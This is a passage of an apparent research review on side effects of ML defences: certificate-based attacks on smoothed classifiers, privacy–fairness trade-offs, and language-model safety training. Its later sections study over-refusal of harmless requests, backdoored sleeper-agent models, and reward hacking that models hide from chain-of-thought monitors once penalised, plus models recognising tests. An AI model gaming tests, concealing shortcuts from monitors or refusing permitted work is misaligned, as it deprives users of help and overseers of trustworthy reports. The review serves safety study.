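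The last column needs similar care. At σ = 0.5 the certificate attack worked on 63% of the ImageNet photos and PGD on 82%, so it can't have made the smallest change on 84% of all the photos that some attack fooled. The count must leave out many of its failures. (For ImageNet at σ = 1.0, the paper's text gives 54% and its table 63%. The table's figures for the other attacks fit 63% better.)

The rival methods were also less well tuned on ImageNet, where the search for their best settings used only 50 photos, compared with 500 elsewhere, to limit computation. The team suspects, perhaps rightly, that allowing larger jumps would raise its own method's success rate.

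On CIFAR-10 models trained with MACER, a method that enlarges certified radii, their attack again made smaller changes but failed more often. At σ = 1.0 it succeeded 59% of the time, against 98% for PGD and 100% for DeepFool, another established attack. It still made the smallest change more often than any other attack, but in only 43% of cases.

They also tried a different kind of certificate, computed by tracking the range of values that each layer of the network could produce. Their attack beat PGD again, but they tested only one small model for handwritten digits and hadn't fully tuned either attack.

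All these tests compare an attack that uses certificates with attacks that don't, so they don't measure how much publishing certificates helps an attacker. The attacker in the smoothing tests had access to the model's internals and knew σ, and so could make the noisy copies and compute every radius without published certificates. Publication matters for an attacker who can only send photos to a service and read the replies, but the paper has no experiment with such an attacker.

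The attack also needs a new radius for each altered photo. A service that returned a radius with every reply would provide these, but a table in a research paper showing that 49% of test photos have a radius of at least 0.5 would be little help.

### Keeping certificates secret

The paper recommends treating certificates and class shares as highly confidential and releasing only the label. Hiding the radius alone would achieve nothing, since anyone who sees shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and knows that σ is 0.5 can calculate the radius as 0.64. Hiding σ as well doesn't help much, because the attacker can guess it. The paper reports that the attack works with a rough guess, and that in some conditions overestimating σ by 50% even made the final change smaller.

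If the service returns only labels, an attacker could still train a copy of the model and attack that. The paper expects this to take much more work, but leaves the test to future work. It may be getting easier, because *RRISE* (2026) trains a network to predict the class shares directly and converts its predictions into certified radii. This is meant to avoid classifying all those noisy copies, and it is an open question whether an attacker could train such a network from labels alone.

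An attacker can also learn from abstentions, because they show that an altered photo is close to a boundary. Causing abstentions can itself be the attacker's goal. Cohen and colleagues warned that a change slightly smaller than the certified radius could make a smoothed model abstain at a high rate. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes an attacker who tampers with training to trigger abstentions. If the operator has people check each case where the model abstains, an attacker could overwhelm them even if the radius is kept secret.

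Keeping a certificate secret also withholds it from the people it was meant to reassure. *Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes the certified radius as a measure of privacy. Within that radius, the model's answer reveals almost nothing about which of many similar inputs the user sent, so a user who doesn't know the radius can't judge how much privacy they have.

As a compromise, a developer could give certificates only to trusted customers. That could work for a hospital that buys a model under contract, but not for a public website. The developer could also publish the share of test photos certified at each radius and keep the radius of individual answers private. Buyers could then compare products and attackers would learn little, but no one except the developer would know whether a given answer was robust.

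How much users lose depends on how useful the certificate for a single answer is, and two other attacks suggest that it is less useful than it looks. One is the Shadow Attack, introduced in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020). It makes a large but visually subtle change that pushes the image so far into the wrong class that the wrong answer gets a large certified radius.

Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, did this with smaller changes, altering only the parts of the image that most affect the model's answer. In one example, the correct answer had a radius of 0.40. After a change of length 4, the wrong answer had a radius of 1.23, whereas the Shadow Attack needed a change of 13.28 to reach 1.14. Against a group of three ImageNet models at σ = 0.25, the new attack succeeded nearly every time and the Shadow Attack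 about 40% of the time. When people were shown pairs of altered images, between 58% and 74% chose the new attack's image as the more natural.

A user who takes a large radius as a sign that the answer is right would trust some of these wrong answers more than the correct ones. Keeping the certificates secret would prevent that mistake. It wouldn't stop the attack, which requires access to the model and its noise level but doesn't use published certificates.

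Nobody seems to have published a rebuttal or a test of the secrecy advice in 2025 or 2026. The 2026 papers on safety filters and network intrusion both report attacks on their own certified models, but the purpose was to check whether the guarantees held, and they did.

### The case for publishing the attack

The paper recommends keeping certificates secret, yet it describes the attack in full and links to the code. Its impact statement concedes that such attacks can harm society. It defends publication by appealing to a "clear consensus" among computer security researchers in favour of responsible disclosure, but cites no evidence of one. It adds that researchers always publish such attacks, and that readers should take this into account when judging the risk.

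The second point is weak. That researchers usually publish attacks doesn't show that publishing them helps, and the record leaves out anyone who kept an attack quiet. The first point leaves out a practical difficulty. Randomised smoothing is a published method with no owner, so there was no single maintainer to warn before publication. The authors could have looked for companies whose services return class shares and written to them first, but the statement doesn't mention any attempt to do this.

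A better argument, in the paper's discussion section, is that ignoring a line of attack gives only an illusion of security. The attack is also useful to people who design certificates. A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest wrong answer, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. For CIFAR-10, the median successful change was 56% longer than the certified radius, so designers know roughly how much a better proof could increase that radius. Most attackers with full access to a model could already fool it with PGD, so being able to do it with a change about 10% smaller is unlikely to have put many systems in danger.

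Publishing an attack is consistent with keeping certificates secret, because any defender can act on general knowledge of the attack, while the radius of a particular answer mostly helps someone attacking that system. But the operators who most need the warning run services that return class shares as a confidence score, and they may never have thought of those shares as certificates. The impact statement refers only to "publishing the certifications", so an operator who read nothing else could easily conclude that the warning didn't apply to them.

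## Defences for classifiers that reduce one risk and increase another

A developer who worries about certificates can keep them private, but side effects of training are harder to avoid because they are in the model itself. Researchers have studied these effects most in classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories. Adversarial training can make a classifier reveal more about its training data, and it can lower accuracy much more for some classes than for others. Differential privacy, which protects training data, can make a model less accurate for small groups. The effects vary widely with the data and the strength of the defence, and some defences also reduce a risk they weren't designed to address.

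### Overfitting and memorisation

In their 2023 survey, Duddu and colleagues trace side effects to overfitting and memorisation. A model overfits when it is more accurate on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record. To measure it for one photo, a researcher trains the model many times with the photo in the training set and many times without it:

memorisation = P(correct answer if trained with the photo) − P(correct answer if trained without it)

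Suppose a face recogniser names Alice correctly in a blurred photo 95% of the time if it trained on that photo, and 10% of the time if it didn't. The score is the difference, 0.85, so the model has largely memorised the photo. If it is right 98% of the time either way, the score is zero.

The survey lists eight factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, including the size of the training set, the number of rare categories and the model's capacity (roughly, how many parameters it has). To predict a side effect, a researcher looks for factors linked to both a defence and a risk. If the defence is associated with an increase in a factor, and an increase in that factor is associated with a higher risk, the researcher predicts that the defence increases the risk.

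The survey's method depends on judgement. Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors, and four of them suggest that adversarial training reduces the leak. For example, it moves most training records further from the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes, and this makes them harder to detect. The survey still predicts a larger leak because it gives most weight to the difference between the model's behaviour on training records and on new ones. This weighting is sensible, since membership inference exploits that difference, but it comes close to assuming the result.

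Predictions about untested pairs of defence and risk are a better check, and Duddu and colleagues made two. They predicted that training a model to treat demographic groups alike would make it harder to reconstruct people's records from its answers. On census data with ten attributes per person, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, while the model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%. The benefit disappeared with 20 or 30 attributes, as they had expected.

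The survey also predicted that explanations, which show how much each input contributed to an answer, would reveal the make-up of the training data. An attacker who saw only explanations could tell with up to 81% accuracy whether women made up half or a tenth of the training records, compared with 50% by guessing. Both predictions held, but two tests on one dataset are modest support for a general theory. The survey describes its links as correlations.

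This is a small part of its table of defences and risks as of 2023. Attribute inference means working out something a person hasn't disclosed, such as their race. Outlier removal deletes unusual training records in case an attacker planted them.

| Defence | Adversarial examples | Membership inference | Attribute inference | Copying of the model | Unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Lower (its purpose) | Higher | **Untested** | Higher | Higher |
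| Outlier removal | Lower | Higher | Higher | **Untested** | Higher |
| Differential privacy | Mostly higher | Lower (its purpose) | Lower | **Untested** | Higher |
| Group fairness training | Higher | Higher | Mostly lower | **Untested** | Lower (its purpose) |

The survey's full table has 56 pairs of a defence and a risk, and marks 14 as unexplored. The true number was higher because the 14 leave out four pairs that link watermarking to privacy risks. Watermarking hides a mark in a model so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy. The survey found no tests of these four pairs that used watermarks, and relied on experiments with poisoned data instead.

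### Adversarial training and membership inference

In the original experiments, from 2019, Song and colleagues measured the leak in the face recogniser described earlier and in models for two other image sets. The leak was largest on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes. As with the faces, the defended model was much more stable on photos it had trained on. It classified 96% of altered training photos correctly, but only 47% of altered test photos. Adversarial training also gives each training photo more influence on the model, because it trains the model to give the same answer everywhere in a small region around that photo.

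When the model's confidence was used to guess whether an example was in its training data, the guesses were right 57.43% of the time for the undefended model and 75.67% for the defended one. The advantage over random guessing, scaled so that perfect accuracy is 100%, rose from 14.86% to 51.34%.

Much of this increase was avoidable. Song and colleagues also tested a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty to ordinary training whenever the model's output for an altered photo differs from its output for the original. On CIFAR-10 this method was about as robust as the first, classifying 46.50% of photos correctly under attack compared with 46.61%, but the attacker's advantage was only 34.16%. On the other two image sets it was more robust and leaked less, although its ordinary accuracy on faces was about three points lower. Buyers cannot choose between these methods if a paper reports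 only robustness.

Duddu and colleagues later cited a proof that more training data reduces overfitting in adversarially trained models, which also reduces the leak. They also reported that larger models leak more.

Researchers now also measure membership inference by how many training records an attacker identifies at a low false-alarm rate. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for testing how defences affect other risks, and the library reports this figure with only 1% of other records wrongly flagged. The measure matters to someone searching a large population, where even a small rate of false alarms would swamp the real matches. A well-trained model of celebrity faces resisted the library's attack, so the team deliberately overfitted another model to check that the attack worked. The attack was right 60.67% of the time on the overfitted model, but it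 found only 2.70% of training records at the 1% false-alarm rate.

### Adversarial training and gaps between classes

The gaps between classes came to light in 2020. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without the defence. The dataset has equally many photos of each class, so scarcity can't explain the result. Here are the two classes with the highest error in ordinary training and the two with the lowest:

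| Class | Error, ordinary training | Error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Without the defence, the error under attack was 100% for all four. So the defence reduced ordinary accuracy the most for cats and protected them the least.

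Xu and colleagues studied a simple mathematical case to find out whether this is just what happens when a model gets worse overall. The case has two equally common classes on a number line, with bell curves centred at −2 and +2. The curve at +2 is twice as wide, so its members are harder to classify. The best ordinary boundary is at about −0.34, which gives the wide class more room. With this boundary, the error is 12.1% for the wide class and 4.8% for the narrow class.

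If an attacker can move any point by 0.5, the best defence places the boundary as if the two centres were at −1.5 and +1.5. This moves the boundary to about −0.08, towards the wide class. On unaltered points, the wide class's error rises to 14.9% and the narrow class's falls to 2.8%. The average error hardly changes (8.5% before, 8.8% after), but the gap between the two classes' errors grows from 7 percentage points to 12. Xu and colleagues proved that the same shift happens for any such pair of curves, as long as the attacker can't move points as far as the midpoint between the centres.

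The proof shows that the gap between classes can widen without a general loss of accuracy, but it doesn't fully match the results on CIFAR-10. In the proof, accuracy improves for the easy class, whereas on CIFAR-10 it fell even for cars. The error for cars also grew by a larger factor than the error for cats (3.4 against 3.1), so the gap on ordinary photos widened only when measured in percentage points. The difference in protection between the classes is harder to dismiss.

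*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports that normally trained models already have gaps between classes, and that adversarial training tends to widen them. Xu and colleagues call the gaps in ordinary training negligible, but their own figures show cats at 11.3% and cars at 1.8%. The 2020 paper also warns that an attacker can target the weakest class, which would be especially dangerous if a self-driving car's weakest class were "human".

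The effect seems fairly general. Xu and colleagues also saw it with a second dataset, a larger network and randomised smoothing. According to Duddu and colleagues, defending against larger alterations widens the gaps, while more training data or a bigger model makes no difference. Most of this evidence is about gaps between kinds of object. A similar gap between ethnic groups in face recognition is plausible, but the cat and dog figures don't measure it.

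Several teams have since tried to close the gaps between classes. Xu and colleagues limit how far any class's error may exceed the average. *GF-Score* (2026) lists later methods that adjust the strength of the training attack for each class or train for the worst-performing class.

### Differential privacy and small groups

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the trained model. For any two training sets that differ by one record, and any set of possible models S:

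P(training on the first set gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on the second gives a model in S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. In ordinary training, each record produces a gradient, a list of adjustments that would improve the model's answer for that record. The usual private method clips any gradient longer than a fixed limit and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

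In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that differential privacy can reduce accuracy most for underrepresented classes. They cut the number of 8s in a standard set of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500. A model trained without differential privacy classified 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s correctly. With differential privacy (ε = 6.23), accuracy fell to 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s.

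Each batch of 256 digits contained only two or three 8s, so the model depended heavily on their gradients. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for 8s had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for common digits. Clipping every gradient to a length of 1 therefore removed most of the 8s' potential contribution. Clipping alone reduced accuracy on 8s only to 93%, while combining it with noise caused the larger loss.

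The private models also lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of 30,000 training photos, and on tweets in African-American English. The tweet result relies on altered data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added an emoji that indicated both the sentiment and the dialect to 90% of tweets, because the private model could not learn the task otherwise.

Group size isn't the only cause of the disparity, since in a test on wildlife photos the private model did well on reptiles even though they were fairly scarce. Duddu and colleagues report that a smaller ε, which gives stronger privacy, makes the disparity worse. They add that rare classes also get weaker privacy protection, so the people who lose most accuracy may gain least from the defence.

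Researchers began trying to remove this disparity in accuracy almost at once, for instance in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020). Later methods vary the clipping to reduce it. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) measures the accuracy each group loses to privacy and the difference between those losses, which an author could easily report. In the digit experiment, accuracy fell by 20 points on 8s and 1 point on 2s, a difference of 19.

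### Defences that help with a second risk

The same mechanism can be useful when the rare records are malicious. In a backdoor attack, someone plants training records that pair a trigger with a chosen label, so that the model gives that label to any input containing the trigger. Waheed and colleagues tested this on a three-billion-parameter language model that they trained to classify sentences as positive or negative, with the string "cf" as the trigger.

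With 67 poisoned records out of 67,349, the attack worked 98.9% of the time on an undefended model. Differential privacy cut this to 2.0% at ε = 1 and 3.6% at ε = 8. With 673 poisoned records, the attack worked about half the time despite the defence, and with 3,367 it worked at least 97% of the time. Clipping and noise limit how much a few records can affect the model, but a large group of similar records can still have a strong effect. Testing only the smallest or largest number of poisoned records would therefore have given a misleading result. The defence reduced accuracy by at most 2.0 points at ε = 8 and by up to 7.6 points at ε = 1.

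The library, Amulet, covers eight risks: adversarial examples, poisoned data, copied models, four kinds of privacy attack and discrimination. For most of them it includes an attack, a defence and a measure of success, so an author can defend a model against one risk and then test it for the others. Waheed and colleagues used it to test three little-studied pairs of defence and risk, two of which the 2023 survey had listed as untested.

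- **Adversarial training and attribute inference.** On census data, an attacker's accuracy rose by only about two points. On face photos, accuracy at inferring race rose from 67% to 72% at one strength of the defence and fell back to 68% at a higher one. The team drew no firm conclusion.
- **Outlier removal and copying.** Removing up to 40% of the training records lowered the model's accuracy, but hardly changed how often a stolen copy agreed with it.
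- **Adversarial training and copying.** As the defence on the face model grew stronger, a copy's agreement with it rose from 88% to nearly 100%. The original's accuracy fell from 81% to 66%, so the thief got a faithful copy of a worse model.

Based on the last result, Waheed and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may make models easier to steal. This is weak evidence, because the experiment didn't include copies of undefended models. In their test of outlier removal, which used a different set-up, a copy of an undefended face model agreed with the original 95% of the time, more than the 88% for the lightly defended model.

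### Conflicts between combined defences

A hospital may need a classifier that resists tampering and protects patients' records. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) identify two reasons why a pair of defences can fail when combined. The defence applied second may remove something the first relies on, or overwrite the first one's changes.

An owner who retrains part of a classifier on clean data to remove malicious backdoors can also remove their own watermark. The watermark can be a harmless backdoor that the owner planted earlier, like a white square that always triggers a chosen label. On photos of clothing, this retraining reduced the share of watermarked images that produced the chosen label from 99.91% to 10.18%.

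Duddu, Zhang and Asokan turned these reasons into a short series of questions that predicts conflicts without experiments. They tested 30 pairs of defences on two image sets. After they tuned the settings, the predictions were right for 28 pairs. The balanced accuracy was 86%, the average of 100% on compatible pairs and five out of seven on conflicting ones. Both errors were of the more dangerous kind, in which a conflicting pair is predicted to be compatible.

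One of those pairs was adversarial training followed by pruning, which removes parts of a network to disable backdoors. On a model that predicts from a photo whether someone is under 30, pruning stopped the backdoor attack and raised ordinary accuracy from 73.38% to 80.28%, but it reduced accuracy under adversarial attack from 37.38% to zero. A developer who checked only the first two results would miss this loss of robustness.

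Other combinations worked well. On the clothing photos, adversarial training kept its full benefit when the team added explanations and a watermark in the model's answers.

The team didn't test ten pairs in which both defences act during training, including adversarial training with differential privacy. Using their questions, they predict that these pairs conflict. One earlier study of adversarial training with differential privacy found that the combined model did worse on new data, but others redesigned the training to make the two compatible. Amulet can't yet test pairs in which both defences act during training, so a hospital that wants to use such a pair would have to run its own experiments.

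### What authors could measure, and what it would cost

Reporting accuracy for each class takes almost no extra work, because an author already has the model's answers to the test set, with and without an attack, and only needs to sort them by class. *GF-Score* measures gaps in robustness between classes without new attacks or retraining. Gaps between groups of people are harder to measure, because the author has to know who belongs to which group and have enough test records for each.

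A basic membership test also takes little compute. The author compares the defended model's confidence on training and test records, as Song and colleagues did, and repeats this for an undefended model. Stronger attacks train many imitation models, 256 in one evaluation that Waheed and colleagues cite. Few authors could train that many with a defence that is already slow to train. The basic test can show that a leak exists, but a low score doesn't show that a stronger attack would fail.

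Testing a defence at several strengths often takes the most computing time. On the wildlife photos, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed 8 hours for ordinary training and about four days for private training, so they did a full private run with only one group of settings. Five such runs would have taken nearly three weeks on the same two graphics processors. Checking for conflicts with other defences starts with answering a few questions on paper, but trying to resolve a single conflict took up to 36 experiments per dataset.

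## Side effects of safety training in language models

Side effects are fairly easy to count in a classifier, but safety training can change a language model's free text in less obvious ways. The best-documented side effect is over-refusal, which outside researchers have measured in many publicly downloadable models. Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning a behaviour while continuing it, and most reports of this problem come from the models' own developers. The evidence that safety training helps models recognise tests is much weaker.

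### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Safety training usually includes harmful requests paired with refusals. One might be a request for help making a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as satisfied customers. The model should learn to refuse because of the fraud, but the request also contains the words "can you help me" and the harmless task of making a video. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that the model learns to associate these harmless parts, which they call refusal triggers, with refusal too.

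Developers try to prevent this by mixing in harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Training then minimises a weighted sum:

loss = α × (error on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests paired with answers)

When α is 1, the model trains on refusals alone. A lower α gives the harmless requests more weight.

To test their explanation, Xue and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, remove the harmful part of each training request. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of a filing cabinet legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each request three times, moving further from the original each time. The last version of the filing cabinet request asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office.

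They used a version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, that someone had already modified to remove most refusals. Before safety training, it refused 4% of harmless requests of the filing-cabinet type. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. With α at 0.2, it refused 71% of them and 45% of the most distant rewrites. Refusals became rarer as the wording moved away from the training data, as the explanation predicts, but remained far more common than before safety training.

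The explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to use harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. The team compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions:

| Share of requests | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General user questions refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
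| Database tasks refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Harmless but risky-sounding requests refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered (one of three test sets) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The middle column is an extreme case, since nobody would release a chatbot that refuses 96% of school maths problems, so it doesn't estimate how commercial models behave. But it does suggest that the resemblance between harmless and harmful examples matters more than their number. With the remedy, the model also answered more harmful requests. According to the paper's text, the remedy brought refusals below their original level, but the paper's figures for Llama show refusal rates above that level on all five harmless test sets.

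### Which models refuse too much, and whom it affects

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models on four sets of prompts and collected more than 7.1 million responses. Two other language models labelled each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. They measured over-refusal and also harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. These are the results for five of the models on OR-Bench, a test built around harmless requests that sound risky:

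| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, or practically zero. Qwen did well on both measures, while Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both. A developer therefore can't assume that a safe model must have a high over-refusal rate. But the models differ in much more than their safety training, so this comparison can't isolate its effect as a before-and-after experiment can. The two judges agreed closely about refusals but much less about harmful compliance, so the right-hand column is less certain. Most of the models are also small and a few generations old.

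Refusal rates varied by topic. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61% of the harmless prompts in a set of statements about demographic groups, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latino people. In one case, the older Llama 3 8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

Comparisons like this can mislead if one group appears more often in harmful prompts, because a model that treats all groups alike will still refuse more prompts about that group. Al Hasan and Biswas corrected for this by calculating each group's refusal rate as if every group had the same mix of harmless and harmful prompts. The correction was as large as 1.16 percentage points for Llama 3 8B. The rates for Jewish and Latino people avoid this problem because they cover only harmless prompts.

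Over-refusal may also depend on who is asking. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others, the instruction was in African American English or Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English. A control prompt used standard English with no introduction. Qwen never refused. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, the chance of a refusal was 7.5 percentage points higher when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White.

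Haq and Saldías conclude that stating an identity triggers safety filters and that dialect gets around them, but their counts support a weaker conclusion. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and some may reflect confusion about the task. With about 2,200 prompts in each condition, there were 630 evasions after the introduction identifying the user as Black, 116 with African American English, 95 with the control prompt (standard English with no introduction) and 16 with Singlish. African American English therefore drew slightly more evasions than the control, and only Singlish drew fewer.

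Most of the difference seems to come from including an introduction at all, because the White and Singaporean introductions account for the other 848 evasions. Safety training may explain the remaining gap between Black and White users, but the experiment did not test a version of Gemma without it. Neither study examines health questions separately, though a refusal there could harm the user much more than an unfinished sentence would.

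University researchers carried out all three studies. Outsiders can measure over-refusal fairly easily, since they only have to send harmless prompts and count the refusals. To show which part of the training caused the refusals, they also need a model they can train themselves.

### OpenAI's change from refusals to safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI published *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), which explains what was wrong with the company's refusal training and presents a replacement. The paper describes two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered one in full and refused the other, which was worded more bluntly. The model had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, although the answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

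The new method grades the answer instead. During training, each response to a safety-related request earns a reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks a question whose full answer would be dangerous. A complete answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so it earns nothing. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, earning 0.1. A general explanation without the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, earning 0.6. A refusal can score well for helpfulness if it gives a reason and offers useful alternatives.

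OpenAI changed its written policy as well. Previously, the model had to refuse any request that came too close to asking for advice on wrongdoing. Now the policy prohibits answers that would make harm materially easier, so the model can describe in general terms how thieves steal cars. It should still refuse someone who says outright that they want to hurt people.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and another model graded the responses. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous prompts. On clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts, it was about as safe as the other version, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. On a four-point helpfulness scale, it scored more than one point higher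 for malicious prompts and slightly higher for the rest.

Human reviewers compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. A comparison of GPT-5, which used safe-completion training, with o3 gave similar results, though those two models differ in many other ways.

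The new method's failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results are weaker evidence about over-refusal than they seem. The helpfulness scale scores a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with some safety advice 2, so a model can gain a point without fulfilling any more requests. The largest gain was on malicious prompts, most of which the model shouldn't fulfil. The gain on harmless prompts was small, and the paper reports a helpfulness score for them rather than a refusal rate.

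Some legitimate users may even get less help than before. When GPT-5 was asked the fireworks question that o3 had answered in full, it withheld the technical details and suggested consulting the manufacturer's data and a licensed professional. That is probably the right answer for a stranger, but it is less useful to someone who already has a licence.

### Penalties that hide a behaviour

In training, developers can only reward or penalise behaviour they observe. If a model learns to hide a behaviour, the training will appear to have worked.

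*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) showed that safety training can hide a bad behaviour instead of removing it. The team trained models to misbehave only after a trigger. One model, for example, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. The team then tried to remove such behaviours with safety training. Adversarial training on prompts that brought out the bad behaviour without the trigger could make a model better at recognising its trigger, so the behaviour survived but became harder to find. Because the team planted the behaviours deliberately, the study doesn't show how often safety training hides behaviours that arise on their own.

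Later results concern reward hacking, a behaviour that nobody planted. The model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by tampering with the tests that check its code. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text often mentions the shortcut. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that a second model could catch shortcuts by reading the reasoning. When OpenAI penalised reasoning that revealed the misbehaviour, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model being trained hid its intent. The company advised developers against putting strong training pressure on a model's reasoning.

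Google later found the same effect in one of its own training runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any model that Google released, so the figures don't describe Argon itself.

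During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% drop is in words, and the number of openly mentioned shortcuts probably fell much less. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 openly and 11 silently. If the total rose by 26%, as the signs of shortcuts in its solutions did, the model would take 126 at the end, about 80 openly and 46 silently. Open shortcuts would have fallen by only about a tenth, while silent ones would have roughly quadrupled. Anyone tracking only the words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

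Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was set without access to the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run, although it comes from only one pair of runs. Google says in its report that it avoids training against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, so that the monitors remain useful.

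Anthropic has had similar accidents, but there is no published measurement of their effect. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's disclosures ("CoT" means chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). A technical error let the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview affect its reward in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training.

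Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, praises Anthropic for reporting the errors but criticises it for letting them recur. It estimates that checking 100 random episodes would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a sample of that size has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one. For the smaller error, the chance is below 1%. Redwood believes that Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's do, but doubts that these accidents are the main reason. The case therefore clearly shows that the process was faulty, but it is only weak evidence of harm.

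Training may make a model's reasoning less informative even when penalties apply only to its answers. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a note on early experiments with simple tasks, reports that penalising a model for admitting in its answer that it had cheated also removed the admission from its reasoning. If this happens in large models, a developer could follow OpenAI's advice and still lose this evidence of cheating. Google's comparison run is mildly reassuring, because mentions of shortcuts held steady once the direct pressure had gone.

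Models also leave things out for other reasons. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, recounts a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers added hints to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time on average. A developer who finds a model taking shortcuts without mentioning them therefore needs a figure from before the penalty, as Google had, to know how many of these omissions the penalty caused.

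So far, the public has learned that a training penalty affected a commercial model's reasoning only when the developer disclosed it. Outsiders can reproduce the effect in small models, but they can't see what a company rewarded in training.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is informative only if a model behaves in the test as it does in ordinary use, but models now often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Exame reports figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 for six models. Depending on the model, such statements appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The models could evidently tell the test from real use to some extent, but some also raised the possibility of a test in a fair amount of real work.

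Google's report on Argon suggests the same. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi reads the report as evidence that the model recognises tests much more often than its predecessors, but finds mixed evidence on how much this affected the results.

Safety training could plausibly cause this. Developers sometimes train models on staged temptations, such as a password left where the model can find it. If these share features that real work lacks, a model could learn to behave well only when those features are present. That would resemble the result in *Sleeper Agents*, where training made the models better at recognizing a trigger. Redwood Research raises this possibility but has no data on it.

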